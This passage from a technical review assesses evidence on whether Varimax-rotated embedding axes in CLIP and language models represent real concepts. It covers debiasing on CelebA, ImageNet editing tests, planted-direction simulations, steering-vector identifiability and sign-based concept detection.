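**CelebA.** Worst-group accuracy rose by 0.9 points, but 0.7 of those points came from reconstructing the embeddings from all 50 concepts, before any deletion. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy widened from 7.0 to 7.5 points because the average improved more. Compared with the reconstruction, deletion more than doubled the gap. Zhao and colleagues correctly highlight that the edited embeddings had the highest average and worst-group accuracy, but deletion did not make performance more equal.

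Removing one cue can also leave others in place or strengthen them. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, found that projecting a concept out of embeddings like CLIP's reduces bias related to that concept but can amplify shortcuts based on other concepts. For example, removing the eyeglasses concept from portrait embeddings might make a classifier rely more on some other feature, and better accuracy across groups with and without eyeglasses would not reveal this.

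### Editing ImageNet classes

*SCoCCA* includes an outside test of Varimax on 500 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using the larger ViT-L/14 model. The study matched each Varimax axis with one class and trained a separate classifier to recognise the classes. It then edited the embeddings and measured how the classifier's probabilities changed.

The ablation test deleted the concept matched with an image's class, and the insertion test moved that concept's loading to another class. The table compares Varimax with *SCoCCA*'s own method, with SpLiCE, and with TCAV, an older method that learns each concept direction from examples.

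| | Varimax | *SCoCCA* | SpLiCE | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the original class's probability after ablation | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Rise in the new class's probability after insertion | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Zero-shot accuracy after reconstruction | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of the reconstruction | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

CLIP's own zero-shot accuracy was 0.75, so the Varimax reconstruction lost some class information. This loss may have raised the ablation score, because the test compares the original embedding with an edited reconstruction. The insertion score is more convincing, because insertion works only if the new axis points towards the new class, and a poor reconstruction would normally make it harder to raise that class's probability.

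This is better evidence for the rotation than reconstruction is. An SVD axis would probably mix many classes, so moving one loading would have a smaller effect. But the study didn't test unrotated PCA axes, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.75 is due to Varimax. ImageNet also suits Varimax because each of the 500 classes is rare, so the result might not carry over to common concepts such as grass or people.

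Varimax did less well on the study's sparsity measure. On average, the ten largest terms accounted for 33% of the squared loadings with Varimax, compared with 89% for SpLiCE. If Varimax used 500 axes, one for each class, Gaussian loadings with equal variances would give about 14%. The Varimax loadings are more concentrated than that, but a typical image is still far from being described by a few concepts. Some of the concentration could also come from the unequal variances in UD, and an unrotated baseline would have shown whether it did.

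The axes were less precise on new images. *SCoCCA* used concepts fitted on ImageNet to search MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For "microwave", Varimax returned pictures of whole kitchens. For "traffic light", the competing methods often returned general roads or stop signs. An axis can apparently respond to an object's usual surroundings as well as the object itself. However, the paper shows only a few examples, and it was written to demonstrate a method that competes with Varimax.

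### A test with a planted direction

The correct concept directions in real embeddings are unknown, so one test is to plant a known direction and see whether Varimax recovers it. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, did this with English GloVe embeddings and with random Gaussian data. They generated an artificial outcome from a main direction and a second direction, called a suppressor. They then used partial least squares (PLS), which finds directions related to an outcome, to obtain a plane, and rotated the axes within it using Varimax.

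The second Varimax axis did not recover the suppressor. The absolute cosine between the two was 0.04 to 0.29, close to what a random direction would give. But the axis had a correlation of 0.19 to 0.35 with the outcome, and a significance test detected a relation in 80% to 100% of the simulations. An analyst would therefore have had good statistical evidence for a direction that was not the planted one.

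The rotation was probably not the main cause of this failure. Suppose the outcome is linear, with d₁ as the main direction, d₂ as the suppressor and ε as noise. Then

$$y=\alpha(x\cdot d_1)+\beta(x\cdot d_2)+\varepsilon = x\cdot(\alpha d_1+\beta d_2)+\varepsilon.$$

The outcome depends on x only through the combined direction αd₁ + βd₂, so with Gaussian x the two original directions can't be recovered from the data. In a related simulation with two planted directions, the plane PLS found was also far from the plane they span, with an average cosine between the planes of only 0.41 to 0.45 for GloVe. Varimax can only choose axes within the plane PLS finds.

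The study therefore doesn't contradict the identification theorems, which assume that the SVD has already found the right space and that the loadings are independent and leptokurtic. It does show that predicting an outcome is different from recovering a cause. Similarly, deleting an axis can improve a classifier even if the axis doesn't represent the concept it is labeled with.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki also prove that rotating the axes leaves the predictions of an ordinary regression unchanged, because the coefficients rotate with the axes. If T contains the scores, b the coefficients and R the rotation, then (TR)(R'b) = Tb. A test of how well the whole subspace predicts an outcome therefore gives the same p-value for every choice of axes, and a significant result doesn't imply that each Varimax axis is significant.

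### Does the network use these axes?

Varimax finds axes from a collection of inputs, so different collections can give different axes for the same network. For example, CLIP has rotated axes for butterflies and screws on ImageNet, but for particular birds and their backgrounds on Waterbirds. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because Varimax can't find a screw direction in a collection without screws. But if the network represented each concept by one fixed direction, a concept present in both collections should have the same direction in each.

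The choice of subspace can have a similar effect. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki rotated three-dimensional subspaces that predict people's ratings of English words. One end of the third axis had words such as "industrial" and "storage" when the ratings measured how pleasant a word is, and words such as "yummy" and "gourmet" when they measured how exciting it is. The two axes shared none of their top 20 words at either end, although the embeddings were the same. A readable axis may therefore depend on the ratings the analyst chose as well as on the embeddings.

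One way to test whether a network uses a direction is activation steering, which adds a vector along that direction (a steering vector) to the network's internal state to see whether its behaviour changes. A successful intervention shows that the direction affects the output, but *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that many different vectors can have indistinguishable effects. In its experiments, adding perpendicular components to steering vectors preserved 95% to 100% of their original effect.

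A change in behaviour can't show that a Varimax direction is uniquely correct, because other directions can produce the same change. Suppose a linear layer multiplies a state h by a matrix W. Adding v to the state changes the output to hW + vW, and adding v + u has exactly the same effect if uW = 0. In the Waterbirds test, the sign of the embedding's inner product with one vector determines the answer, so changes to the 512-dimensional embedding along the 511 directions perpendicular to that vector have no effect on the answer.

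The same paper lists conditions that can make steering vectors identifiable, including statistical independence, sparsity and checks across several environments or network layers. Independence and sparsity resemble the assumptions behind Varimax, so steering and Varimax can complement each other. A steering test shows whether a direction affects the output, and the distribution of the loadings can help choose among directions with the same effect.

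A network might also have meaningful axes without any rotation. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) looked for 175 categories, such as animals, emotions and professions, in the internal states of four language models. For each category, the method recorded which original coordinates were usually positive or usually negative across 50 example words, then scored any other word by counting how many of its signs matched this pattern.

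The score separated the category's words from the rest of the vocabulary with an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, where AUC is the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member. A trained linear classifier raised the average AUC by only 0.018. Reversing a category's signs while the model was running suppressed the concept in all four models. Control edits of the same size, or to an unrelated set of coordinates, didn't have this effect. Nalagatla concludes that learned rotations add almost nothing for reading such features.

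This doesn't mean that each original coordinate is a concept. The best single coordinate for a category had an average AUC of only 0.77 to 0.84. Features found in the unlabeled search used about 600 to 2,800 coordinates on average, depending on the model. A pattern of signs across many coordinates is a direction, and it can be far from every original axis. For example, a direction with equal weights on 900 coordinates is about 88 degrees from each of their axes.

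Counting signs could also work well after a random rotation, because if a category shifts thousands of coordinates slightly, most rotations would again spread that shift over thousands of coordinates. The original axes would be special only if they scored clearly better than randomly rotated ones. Good scores on the original axes show that an analyst can read concepts without learning a rotation, but they don't rule out a rotated set of axes on which each concept needs only one coordinate.
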